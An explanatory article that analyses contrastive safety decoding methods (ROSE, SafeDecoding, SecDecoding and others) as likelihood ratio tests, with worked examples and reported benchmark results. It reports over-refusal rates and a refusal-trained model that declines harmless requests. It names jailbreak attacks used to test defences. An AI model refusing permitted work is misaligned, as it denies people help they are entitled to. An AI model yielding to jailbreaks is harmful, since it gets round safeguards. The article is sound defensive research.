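# Contrastive safety decoding read as a likelihood ratio test

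## What is contrastive safety decoding, and what is a likelihood ratio test?

Contrastive safety decoding is a family of methods that make a language model's answers safer as it produces them, without retraining. Before each word, a program compares the probabilities that two other models, one safe and one harmful, assign to the candidate words, and shifts the main model's choice towards those the safe model favours. A likelihood ratio test is a statistical procedure from the 1930s for deciding which of two probability distributions produced some data. Both use the ratio of two probabilities, which suggests that the decoder is in effect running a test on its own output. If that were right, the existing theory about error rates and thresholds would apply to it.

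### From logits to text

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary, in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit, of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Picking a token from the probabilities is called decoding.

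*From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), defines a language model by the probability it assigns to a whole text, which is the product of the text's next-token probabilities. A language model can therefore score text as well as write it, and the likelihood ratio requires only scoring. Given a prompt and any text, including one that a person or another model wrote, the model computes the probability that it would have produced exactly that text after that prompt.

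Changing the probabilities at decoding time means adjusting the network's output before the random draw, without changing the network's weights. Subtracting 1 from the logit of "all", for instance, lowers its probability from 0.44 to 0.23 and raises those of the other three words in proportion. Adding an amount c to a logit multiplies that token's unnormalized probability by e^c, and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities sum to one again. The most familiar change of this kind is temperature, which divides every logit by the same number. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and makes the unlikely words even less likely.

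### The contrastive rule

A contrastive method works out the change from two other models. Write p for the next-token probabilities of the served model, the one whose output the user receives, before any steering. Write p_B for the probabilities of the benign model and p_H for those of the harmful one, after the same text so far. (The two need not be separate networks: *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) gets both from a single model by putting opposite prompts in front of the request.) The steered distribution is then

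steered p(token) ∝ p(token) × ( p_B(token) / p_H(token) )^γ

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the exponent γ (gamma) is the contrast weight. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and a larger γ pushes harder. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a rule of this form to keep toxic language out of generated text. They also write it with logits: take the served model's logit and add γ times the difference between the benign and the harmful logit. The two versions agree because a log-probability is just a logit minus a constant that all tokens share, and the final division removes the constant. (Their letter for the weight is alpha, which here stands for an error rate.)

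Suppose, for example, that the served model gives "kill" twice the probability of "stop" as the next word. The harmful model gives "kill" four times the probability that the benign model does, and these two models give the same probability to "stop". With γ = 1, the odds of "kill" against "stop" fall from 2:1 to 1:2. With γ = 2, they fall to 1:8. The program still draws the next word at random, so "kill" remains possible at any finite γ.

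The served model's own p has to stay in the formula, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous and mean nothing. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into this in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they contrasted a large model with a small one to improve the quality of the text rather than its safety. In one of their examples, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Its log ratio of 10.6 was far above those of the sensible candidates. They therefore admit only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

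The same arithmetic can make a model refuse more or refuse less, and it isn't specific to safety. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes methods that add a refusal distribution to a model's scores to make the model more cautious, and another method that subtracts a refusal distribution to make the model refuse less.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

The theory of tests used here goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They doubted that a test based on probability could give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They argued that a test could instead be a "rule of behaviour", a policy which ensures that one is not too often wrong over many cases. For example, a rule might reject a true hypothesis no more than once in a hundred times without showing whether the current case is one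 of those errors.

The benign hypothesis, H0, is that the benign source generated the text, and the harmful hypothesis, H1, is that the harmful source did. If the system rejects H0, it intervenes by refusing, rewriting or cutting the answer short. Intervening on a benign text is a false alarm, or type I error, and the share of benign texts on which this happens is the false alarm rate, alpha. Letting a harmful text through is a missed detection, or type II error, and its rate is called beta. The power of the test, one minus beta, is the share of harmful texts that it catches.

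A system that never intervenes has an alpha of zero and a beta of one, and one that always intervenes has the reverse. Useful systems fall between these extremes. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They write that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose. The investigator can use mathematical theory to control and minimise the two risks, but must decide how to balance them.

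The choice of H0 matters because the usual procedure fixes alpha first and then makes beta as small as that allows. With the benign hypothesis as H0, an operator caps the rate of needless interventions and catches as much harm as possible under that cap. A very cautious operator might instead want to cap the harm that slips through and accept whatever false alarms result. Here H0 is always benign, so a false alarm is always an intervention on harmless text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) also defines a type I error as an unnecessary intervention, but its H0 concerns whether the finished answer is safe rather than which source wrote it.

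### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

If an operator accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the system can reject any set of texts whose total probability under H0 is 1%. There may be many such sets, and they can differ greatly in power. Neyman and Pearson showed that the most powerful test at a given false alarm rate rejects H0 when a text's likelihood ratio, its probability under H1 divided by its probability under H0, is at least some cutoff c. Each value of c gives the most powerful test for its own false alarm rate, alpha.

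To see why, note that alpha limits the total probability under H0 of the texts a test can select. A text's likelihood ratio is the probability it adds under H1 per unit of probability under H0, so it makes sense to select the texts with the highest ratios first. To prove this, compare the set that the cutoff selects with any other set that has the same total probability under H0, and remove the texts that both contain. The remaining texts in each set still have equal total probability under H0. Those left in the first set all have ratios of at least c, while those left in the other set all have ratios below c, since otherwise the cutoff would have selected them too. The other set therefore cannot have a higher total probability under H1, which means it cannot catch more harmful texts.

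The argument requires the ratio for every text, and therefore both distributions in full. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple when it specifies the probability law completely, and composite when it leaves some parameter open. For composite hypotheses, a single best test may not exist. Their standard example is testing whether a normal population has a given mean. The best test against a higher mean rejects when the sample average is too high, and the best test against a lower mean rejects when it is too low, so no single test is best against both. Harmful text, in the ordinary sense, looks composite too. Instructions for fraud and instructions for making a poison use different vocabularies, and the best test against one need not be the best against the other.

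A language model is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, because it assigns a definite, computable probability to every possible text after a given prompt. Two models therefore give two complete probability distributions. This is a large part of what makes the analogy with hypothesis testing attractive, at least for text that one of the two models wrote.

### Scoring one sentence

In practice the tester takes logarithms, which turn the product of next-token probabilities into a sum. The log-likelihood ratio of a text is the sum of (log p_H − log p_B) over its tokens. Positive values favour H1 and negative values favour H0.

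*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives "How to kill a python process" as an example of a prompt that looks toxic but is not, because Python is a programming language and killing a process means stopping a running program. If the answer begins "Use the kill command", the two models might give its four words the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Token | p_B | p_H | log(p_H / p_B) | Sum so far |
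|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| kill | 0.04 | 0.16 | +1.39 | +1.16 |
| command | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.22 |

Logarithms are natural, and the sums are rounded. Multiplying down the columns gives the whole phrase a probability of 0.0024 under the benign model and 0.00192 under the harmful one. The ratio is 0.8, and its logarithm is −0.22, which matches the number at the foot of the table. With the cutoff at zero, a test on the complete phrase would not reject H0. A monitor that applied the same cutoff after every token would have intervened at "kill", one word before the evidence shifted toward the benign model. If the text was benign, that would have been a false alarm.

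The decoder and the tester both use the log ratio, which is +1.39 at "kill" in the table. The contrastive rule multiplies this number by γ and subtracts the result from the served model's log-probability for "kill". The decoder computes the ratio for every candidate token before choosing one, while the tester computes it only for the token in the text and adds it to a running total.

The table does not give error rates. A cutoff of 1 could have a false alarm rate of 10% or 0.1%, depending on how often benign texts score at least 1. Finding that rate requires the distribution of scores over many benign texts, and finding the power requires the distribution over harmful texts. Verdú (2024) makes the general point in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* that the distributions of the log-likelihood ratio under the two hypotheses contain everything relevant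 for telling them apart.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence determines how quickly evidence builds up. It is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation in favor of the distribution that generated the data. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the score tends to rise when the harmful model generates the text and fall when the benign one does, generally at different speeds. At an average of 0.05 per token, it takes about 60 tokens to reach a score of 3, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1.

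Alpha matters in practice because of over-refusal. A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as the one about the Python process, or needlessly alters its answer. The measured rate depends heavily on the test questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, and 15.2 to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and more adversarial set.

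### The proposal as three claims

The idea that contrastive safety decoding is a likelihood ratio test bundles together three claims, which can fail separately.

1. *The decoder's score is a log-likelihood ratio.* The number that the contrastive rule multiplies by γ is, up to its sign, the number that a tester would add up. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) comes close to this thought when it treats the difference between two models' next-token distributions as a measure of the risk that a request is an attack, although it tracks how often models agree and not a log ratio.

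2. *The decoder's action is a test.* When the rule makes a token less probable, it is in effect rejecting the benign hypothesis, and when it leaves the probabilities alone it is accepting it.

3. *The theory of tests therefore gives error rates and thresholds.* An operator could name a tolerable false alarm rate, derive a threshold or a contrast weight from it, and know how much harmful text would still get through. Since text arrives one token at a time, the natural theory to borrow would be that of Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which adds up evidence until it crosses an upper or a lower boundary.

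The practical benefit depends on the third claim, which requires more than the other two. A score can be an exact log-likelihood ratio even if no one compares it with a cutoff. A system can also compare the score with a cutoff at every token even when the text comes from neither of the two models in the ratio.

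## Which two models do contrastive safety methods compare, and what have they achieved?

A decoder's score is a log-likelihood ratio only if the method divides one model's probabilities by another's. The ratio is evidence about harm only if one model represents benign text and the other represents harmful text. Some published methods compute an exact log ratio, some weight the two models unequally, and one subtracts probabilities instead of logarithms. In most of them, the "safe" model is one that the researchers trained or prompted to refuse, and two of the safety methods have no harmful model.

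The reported percentages are more dated than the formulas. The results from 2021 to 2024 are out of date because they come from models such as GPT-2, Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, which are far weaker than the models in use at the end of 2026. Even the two newest sets of safety results below, published in 2025 and 2026, come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

### A weaker model and a toxic model

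Li and colleagues, who contrasted a large model with a small one to improve text quality, took both from the same family: OPT-13B, for example, and OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more often than large ones do, so text that the large model likes much better than the small one should have fewer of these faults. A token's score is

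log p_large(token) − log p_small(token)

if the token passes the plausibility cutoff, and minus infinity otherwise. This is a true log ratio, and the program searches for the continuation with the highest total.

The cutoff excludes nonsense and also keeps the method from passing over obvious choices. After the fragment "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the piece that completes "unicorn", so the log ratio is only 0.0006, which is lower than the scores of some bad continuations. The cutoff removes every other candidate because the large model gives them so little probability, and the program picks the remaining piece whatever its ratio. Because the cutoff can decide the outcome by itself, it is harder to know how much of an improvement comes from the contrast.

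Human raters found the resulting text more coherent. On average across news, Wikipedia and fiction, they preferred it 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens.

DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) applied the contrastive rule to toxic language, with GPT-2 as the served model and a non-toxic and a toxic model as the pair. At any one position, its contrast term is a log ratio plus a constant. The constant changes from one position to the next, so adding up evidence over a text requires log-probabilities instead of logits. DExperts comes closest to the two hypotheses stated in the previous section because its two models differ in the kind of text they generate.

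### One model under two prompts

Training a toxic version of every served model is costly. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, avoided it by running the served model twice with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The ordinary prompt asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers without harmful content. The reverse prompt describes an unhelpful and dishonest assistant that must obey every command and ignore moral and legal constraints. The score is

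logit_S − w × logit_A

where S stands for the safe prompt and A for the adverse one. Zhong and colleagues set w to 0.5 for written answers and to 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

Because w is less than one, this score is not a log ratio, but it contains one. In terms of probabilities,

steered ∝ p_S / p_A^w = p_S^(1−w) × (p_S / p_A)^w

The first factor is a flattened version of the safe-prompted model's distribution, and the second is a likelihood ratio raised to the power w. ROSE always picks the token with the highest score, and raising every score to the same positive power does not change which token that is. For w below one, dividing both exponents by 1 − w therefore leaves ROSE's choice unchanged and gives the contrastive rule from the previous section. The safe-prompted model is both the served and the benign model, and the contrast weight is γ = w / (1 − w), which is 1 when w is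 0.5 and about 2.3 when w is 0.7.

As w approaches one, γ grows without limit, and the ratio comes to outweigh the served model's own probabilities completely. The formula has no plausibility cutoff to exclude the nonsense that the ratio alone can favour. This probably explains part of why, when Zhong and colleagues varied w, safety improved up to 0.7 but had deteriorated by 1.1.

Zhong and colleagues compared ROSE with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, under the same safe prompt. ChatGPT judged the answers. Alpaca-13B's safety score rose from 71.5% to 85.0% on the 200 harmful questions of DangerousQA and from 60.3% to 74.3% on the 1,960 of HarmfulQA. Models with more safety training gained less. Qwen-chat-7B, for example, went from 89.19% to 89.25% on CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour. ROSE did not reduce general helpfulness. On the 804 everyday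 instructions of AlpacaEval, Alpaca-7B's win rate against a reference model rose from 37.3% to 43.2%. The researchers suggest that the reverse prompt also makes ordinary answers worse, so steering away from it improves them.

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept this formula but replaced the handwritten prompts with learned ones, each a series of numerical vectors that an optimiser adjusts while the model's weights stay fixed. The training data were 600 answers to 200 instructions, half of them harmful. Training the safe prompt makes refusals of harmful instructions more probable and compliant answers less probable, and training the adversarial prompt does the opposite. Both prompts are also trained to preserve normal answers to the harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues used a w of 0.5 and greedy decoding throughout, which again amounts to γ = 1.

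The version published in March 2026, *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, tests seven models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks: AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test. On average, 71.4% of answers were harmless with a handwritten safe prompt and no contrast. Contrasting two handwritten prompts, or a safe prompt with no prompt, raised this to about 85%, and contrasting the learned pair of prompts raised it to 92.4%.

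Most of the gain came from models with little safety training. Llama-2-uncensored, which was tuned to follow instructions without any safety examples, rose from 50.4% to 92.2%. Vicuna-13B rose only from 92.2% to 97.2%, and a simple contrast between a safe prompt and no prompt did just as well on that model, at 97.6%. Three of the models also answered 100 ordinary AlpacaEval instructions as a check on helpfulness. Their win rates against an older OpenAI model stayed at 83%, rose from 88% to 89% and fell from 92% to 85%, respectively.

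Zhao and colleagues also tested their method against two jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method raised the harmless rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 21% to 75% under one and from 44% to 96% under the other.

### A model trained to refuse

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, built the benign model by training the served model further on refusals. They took 36 harmful requests, had the model answer each one twice, and kept only the answers that refused, which left at most 72 examples. The other side of the comparison is the served model itself, so SafeDecoding has no harmful model. Its rule is

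steered ∝ p + γ × (p_B − p), with γ = 3

The candidates are tokens that rank near the top for both models. The rule applies only to the first two tokens of an answer, and ordinary decoding produces the rest. Xu and colleagues limited the rule this way because applying it at every step could make answers slow and too cautious. They also relied on an earlier finding that a jailbreak can succeed just by making the answer start with agreement.

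This score is a difference between probabilities, and it can rank words very differently from a log ratio. Suppose the refusing model raises one word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and another's from 0.40 to 0.60. The ratios are 10 and 1.5, so a log ratio favours the first word. The linear rule gives the words values of 0.028 and 1.00, so it strongly favours the second. An extreme ratio between two tiny probabilities therefore does no harm under the linear rule, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not apply to this kind of score.

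Xu and colleagues tested five models of about 7 billion parameters against six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, SAP30 and a set of jailbreak templates. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded 40 to 100% of the time without a defence and 0 to 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. For Llama 2, which already had strong safety training, the highest success rate fell from 32% to 4%. SafeDecoding protected Dolphin, an uncensored model, much less, and attacks on it still succeeded 24 to 100% of the time. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model follows instructions, Vicuna's score fell slightly, from 6.70 to 6.63, and Llama 2's fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

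These success rates can be misleading because they come from a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Any answer without such a phrase counts as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues mention that 31 of 250 answers first refused a harmful request and then complied, and a phrase search would count answers like these as safe. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and these ratings can show a smaller improvement. For the model Guanaco under the DeepInception attack, the success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but the average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54.

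Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, returned to logits and moved the comparison into two small models. One is an ordinary model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The other is a copy that they trained on refusals of 36 harmful prompts and on normal answers to 18 harmless ones. The rule adds their difference to the served model's logits:

served logit + γ_t × (logit of the refusing copy − logit of the ordinary copy)

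The contrast term is again a true log ratio up to a constant, but its weight changes from token to token:

γ_t = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t−1))

Here t is the token's position, and d measures how far the two small models disagree about a fixed list of safety tokens, such as those that open a refusal. If they agree completely, the weight γ_t is zero and nothing changes. When d is 0.1, the weight is 6.3 at the first token and about 0.5 at the fiftieth. At the maximum weight of 10, a token that is twice as probable under the refusing copy gains a factor of about a thousand over a token that is equally probable under both copies.

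The test used 50 harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, and judged responses by the same sort of phrase search. The new method reduced average attack success rates from 68% to 1% for Qwen2-7B, from 63% to 3% for Llama3-8B, from 88% to 8% for Qwen2-72B and from 90% to 12% for Llama3-70B. All but Qwen2-7B were versions with weakened or removed safety training. SafeDecoding matched the new method on Llama3-8B but left the rates at 79% and 71% on the two largest models. The GPT-3.5 results repeat the Qwen2-7B figures for four of their five conditions, so it is safer not to count them as separate evidence. Fifty requests are too few to establish a very low rate, because an attack that never succeeds in 50 attempts may still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

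Wang and colleagues report that SecDecoding reduces helpfulness less than SafeDecoding does. On a five-point scale over 1,000 instructions, Llama3-8B scored 4.37 without a defence, 4.07 with SecDecoding and 2.29 with SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller loss from SafeDecoding on the models they tested, with Vicuna going from 4.25 to 4.07 on a similar test. The side effects of a contrast evidently depend a good deal on the served model.

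The small models used to steer the served model may prefer a different wording for a refusal than it does. The correction can then make both wordings less probable, and an unsafe answer can move up the ranking. Wang and colleagues say this is uncommon.

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, also from 2025, tracks how often models agree, so its measure of risk is not a log ratio.

### Refusing and complying

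The table lists the pairs and scores of the six methods that compare two models token by token.

| Method | Benign side | Harmful side | Is the score a log ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts (2021) | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | Yes, added to the served model's score |
| Contrastive decoding (2022) | Large model | Small model | Yes, above the cutoff |
| ROSE (2024) | Served model, safe prompt | Served model, reverse prompt | Partly: the weights are unequal |
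| SafeDecoding (2024) | Served model trained on refusals | Served model itself | No: a difference of probabilities |
| SecDecoding (2025) | Small model trained mainly on refusals | Same small model before that training | Yes, with a weight that varies by token |
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (2026) | Served model, learned refusing prompt | Served model, learned complying prompt | Partly: the weights are unequal |

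In the last three rows, the two models differ mainly in whether they refuse. Comparing such a pair tests whether a refusing model or a complying model wrote the text. This is different from testing whether the text is harmful, because a good answer to a harmless question also complies.

Take the earlier question about how to kill a Python process. Suppose that a refusing model gives "Use" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, because it expects to begin with an apology, and that a complying model gives it 0.20. The log-likelihood ratio is then +1.39 in favour of the "harmful" source after one word of a perfectly good answer. (The numbers are invented.)

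How often this happens depends on how the refusing model treats harmless requests. Xu and colleagues trained a model only on refusals, and they report that it tended to refuse even harmless prompts. Answering by itself, it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna. SafeDecoding recovers most of the lost quality by steering only two tokens and by restricting the candidates to tokens that the original model also ranks highly.

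Adversarial Contrastive Decoding and SecDecoding address the problem by including harmless requests with normal answers in training. If that worked perfectly, the two models would give the same probabilities on every harmless request, and the log ratio would stay at zero. The ratio would then depend on whether the models process a request as harmful, and its reliability would depend on how they handle borderline requests. One method uses 100 harmless instructions and the other uses 18, which seem unlikely to train the models to handle many borderline requests correctly.

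An experiment in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* suggests that the refusing prompt contributes more to safety than the adversarial prompt. On Llama-3-uncensored, contrasting the two learned prompts made 98 to 100% of answers harmless on three benchmarks. Replacing the adversarial prompt with no prompt left the rates at 97 to 98%, while replacing the refusing prompt with no prompt reduced them to between 10% and 23%. Rates for Llama-2-uncensored also collapsed without the refusing prompt, but removing the adversarial prompt had a larger effect than it did on the Llama 3 model, lowering the rate on HarmfulQA from 95% to 68%.

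The main results for ROSE, SafeDecoding, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding and SecDecoding include general quality scores but not refusal rates on harmless requests, which would show how often these methods intervene needlessly. For example, XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts, and Zhong and colleagues report results for the harmful ones. Everyday instructions include few borderline requests, so a model can refuse many such requests and still get a high quality score on everyday instructions. An operator can therefore learn something from these experiments about the missed detection rate, but almost nothing about the false alarm rate.

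### How much does the comparison itself contribute?

Better results from a contrastive decoder do not prove that the contrast caused them. The strongest evidence on this comes from research on image captions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies methods meant to stop models from describing objects that are not in a picture. These methods compare the model's output on the normal input with its output on a degraded one. The degraded input is a noisy picture in Visual Contrastive Decoding, a misleading prompt in Instruction Contrastive Decoding, and only the least informative parts of the picture in Self-Introspective Decoding. At the usual setting, the rule adds the difference between the normal and degraded logits to the normal logit. Apart from a plausibility cutoff, this picks the same top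 token as ROSE's formula with a w of 0.5.

A July 2026 study compared two contrastive methods with sampling that kept the cutoff but dropped the contrast, and with plain greedy decoding. Three models described 500 images. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
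| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

With one exception, on LLaVA, the cutoff alone beat both contrastive methods, and greedy decoding did best. The cutoff removes improbable tokens and so moves sampling towards greedy decoding, which apparently accounts for most of the benefit. Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. The noise did better than Visual Contrastive Decoding (51.4% against 57.2%) and about as well as Self-Introspective Decoding.

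They also examined how well the contrast detects hallucinations, which bears directly on whether it works as a test. LLaVA answered 9,000 questions about whether a given object was in a picture. Among the "yes" answers, 257 to 261 were hallucinations, depending on the method, and 3,453 were correct. The three methods penalized "yes" more for a randomly chosen hallucination than for a randomly chosen correct answer 52%, 64% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding one fixed number to the score for "yes" on every question gave better accuracy than any of the three methods.

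This happened because the model with the degraded input still had most of the information about which objects were present, and the subtraction cancelled that information. A log ratio keeps only the differences between the two models' predictions, however much information each model has.

The result does not transfer directly to safety. ROSE, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding and SecDecoding all used greedy decoding in their experiments, so a shift from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain their gains. The comparisons with noise and with a fixed number are more worrying because they test whether the particular pair of models matters.

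Zhong and colleagues also tested a variation that replaced the reverse prompt with nonsense about a polka-dotted, pineapple-scented juggler. On CValues, Alpaca-7B scored 68.8% without a contrast, 71.7% with the nonsense prompt and 72.5% with the reverse prompt, so the nonsense prompt produced about four-fifths of the reverse prompt's gain. On SafetyBench, a larger multiple-choice test, the nonsense prompt produced no gain, while the reverse prompt added about one point in Chinese and half a point in English.

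The safety counterpart of adding a fixed number would be to favour the opening of a refusal equally on every request. Wang and colleagues did something close to this in a preliminary experiment with 100 jailbreak prompts and no second model. Forcing each answer to begin with "I'm" cut the attack success rate from 85% to 19% for Qwen2-7B and from 85% to 38% for Vicuna-7B, so a good part of the protection can come from the first word alone. But a fixed opening also applies to harmless requests. The advantage of comparing two models would have to be that it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and an attack success rate cannot measure that.

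## Is steering by a likelihood ratio the same as testing with one?

A likelihood ratio test either rejects the benign hypothesis for a given text or does not, so we can estimate its false positive rate by counting how often it rejects benign texts. A contrastive decoder also uses the log-likelihood ratio, but it computes new next-token probabilities at every position and does not decide which source wrote the text. An operator therefore cannot determine an error rate from the decoder's contrast weight, γ.

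### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. Token A is harmless in itself, but the harmful source produces it more often.

| Next-token probabilities | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Benign model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Steered, γ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Steered, γ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The ratio p_B / p_H is 1/4 for A and 4 for B. With γ = 1, the contrastive rule multiplies the served model's probability of 0.5 for each by these ratios. This gives 0.125 and 2, which normalize to about 0.06 and 0.94. With γ = 0.5, the rule multiplies by the square roots of the ratios, 1/2 and 2, and the normalized probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

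For a test that examines a single token, the natural rule is to intervene on A and let B pass. The benign model writes A 20% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 20%. The harmful model writes B 20% of the time, so the missed detection rate is also 20%. An operator who tolerates only 5% false alarms could intervene on a random quarter of the As, but would then miss 80% of the harmful model's tokens. These rates depend only on p_B, p_H and the rule for intervening, not on γ or the served model's p.

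The 6% in the last row is the frequency with which A still appears, not an error rate. The share of tokens that steering changes is a better candidate for an error rate. If the program keeps the original token wherever the new probabilities allow, lowering A's probability from 0.50 to 0.06 turns A into B in 44% of draws. This share depends on the models as well as on γ. With a milder pair, in which the harmful model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the benign model gives it 0.4, the same γ of 1 changes only 19% of draws.

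Using the benign model as the served model shows how much steering changes benign text. With the original pair and γ = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.20 to less than 0.02, so steering replaces about 18% of the tokens even though the benign model wrote all of them. An operator could measure a rate like this on real text to estimate how often steering alters it needlessly. The rate can't be calculated from γ alone because it also depends on the models' probabilities, which change at every position.

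### What the contrast weight measures

Chang, Cohen and Sung worked out what this kind of steering optimises. Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, study a decoder that compares one model's predictions with and without a piece of evidence in the prompt. The argument works for any score on the tokens, including log(p_B / p_H). Among all possible next-token distributions, the steered one maximises

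γ × (average of log(p_B / p_H)) − (KL divergence from the served model)

The first term rewards tokens that the benign model favours, and the second penalises moving away from the served model. In the two-token example with γ = 1, the steered distribution scores 0.75. Always choosing B scores 0.69, the milder distribution (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.64, and leaving the served model unchanged scores zero.

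γ is therefore an exchange rate. It sets how much departure from the served model the operator will accept for each unit of log ratio. The Neyman-Pearson lemma instead starts from a fixed budget of false alarms, and its solution is a cutoff. The solution to the decoder's problem is a smooth reweighting, and no false alarm budget appears anywhere in it. There may be good reasons to set γ to 1 or 2, but they are the sort of reasons people have for choosing a temperature.

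### Past evidence

Unlike a likelihood ratio test, the usual contrastive decoder keeps no running total of the log ratios. The earlier text still has some influence, because both models condition their predictions on it.

Suppose one text has a log-likelihood ratio of +8 and another has −8, so the odds are about 3,000 to 1 for the harmful source in the first and against it in the second. If the models make the same next-token predictions for both texts, the decoder applies the same correction to both. A test would already have rejected the benign hypothesis for the first text and found strong evidence for it in the second. SecDecoding changes its weight from token to token, but it bases the weight on the models' current disagreement and a fixed decay, not on the evidence so far.

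The decoder also loses information when it makes the probabilities sum to one at each position. If the probability of every complete text were instead multiplied by (p_B / p_H)^γ and normalised once at the end, each text's whole likelihood ratio would count. The decoder normalises at each token, and the totals it divides by vary. With γ = 1, the total in the two-token example is 2.125, but it is only 0.625 at a position where the served model favours A by 0.9 to 0.1. Dividing by the smaller total makes every continuation from that position more probable, which offsets part of the penalty on a text that has reached a passage where the served model favours harmful tokens.

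### Steered text follows neither hypothesis

Once a decoder has steered the served model, the text usually comes from neither the benign source nor the harmful one, so both hypotheses are false. This matters if an operator wants to steer an answer and then use the same ratio to check it. In the two-token example, the average log-likelihood ratio per token, positive when it favours the harmful hypothesis, is:

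| Source of the text | Average per token |
|---|---|
| Harmful model | +0.83 |
| Served model, unsteered | 0.00 |
| Benign model | −0.83 |
| Served model steered with γ = 1 | −1.22 |

By the likelihood ratio, steered text looks more benign than text from the benign model. If the predictions were the same at every position, the log-likelihood ratio would total about −12 on average over ten steered tokens, compared with −8 over ten tokens from the benign model.

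In the extreme case where the served model is the harmful model itself, steering with γ = 1 gives p_H × (p_B / p_H), which is exactly p_B. The output then has the same distribution as benign text, so no test on it can have a detection rate above its false alarm rate. That would be fine if the ratio captured everything harmful about a text, but both models may give a dangerous phrase the same probability. Steering then leaves the phrase alone and reduces the surrounding words that would have helped a test detect it, so the text gets a better score even though it is still dangerous. A cutoff that the operator set on ordinary benign text will then produce fewer false alarms than intended and miss more harm.

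Experiments on general answer quality show the same drift. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on preference data, which marks the better of two answers to a prompt. They then contrasted each trained model with its earlier version at various strengths. Stronger contrast produced answers with a higher log ratio between the same two models. Scores from a separate reward model, which rates answers directly, rose substantially up to about the middle of the range. Beyond that, they stayed fairly high while the log ratio kept rising. When the contrast is strong, a rising ratio is therefore probably a poor sign of further improvement.

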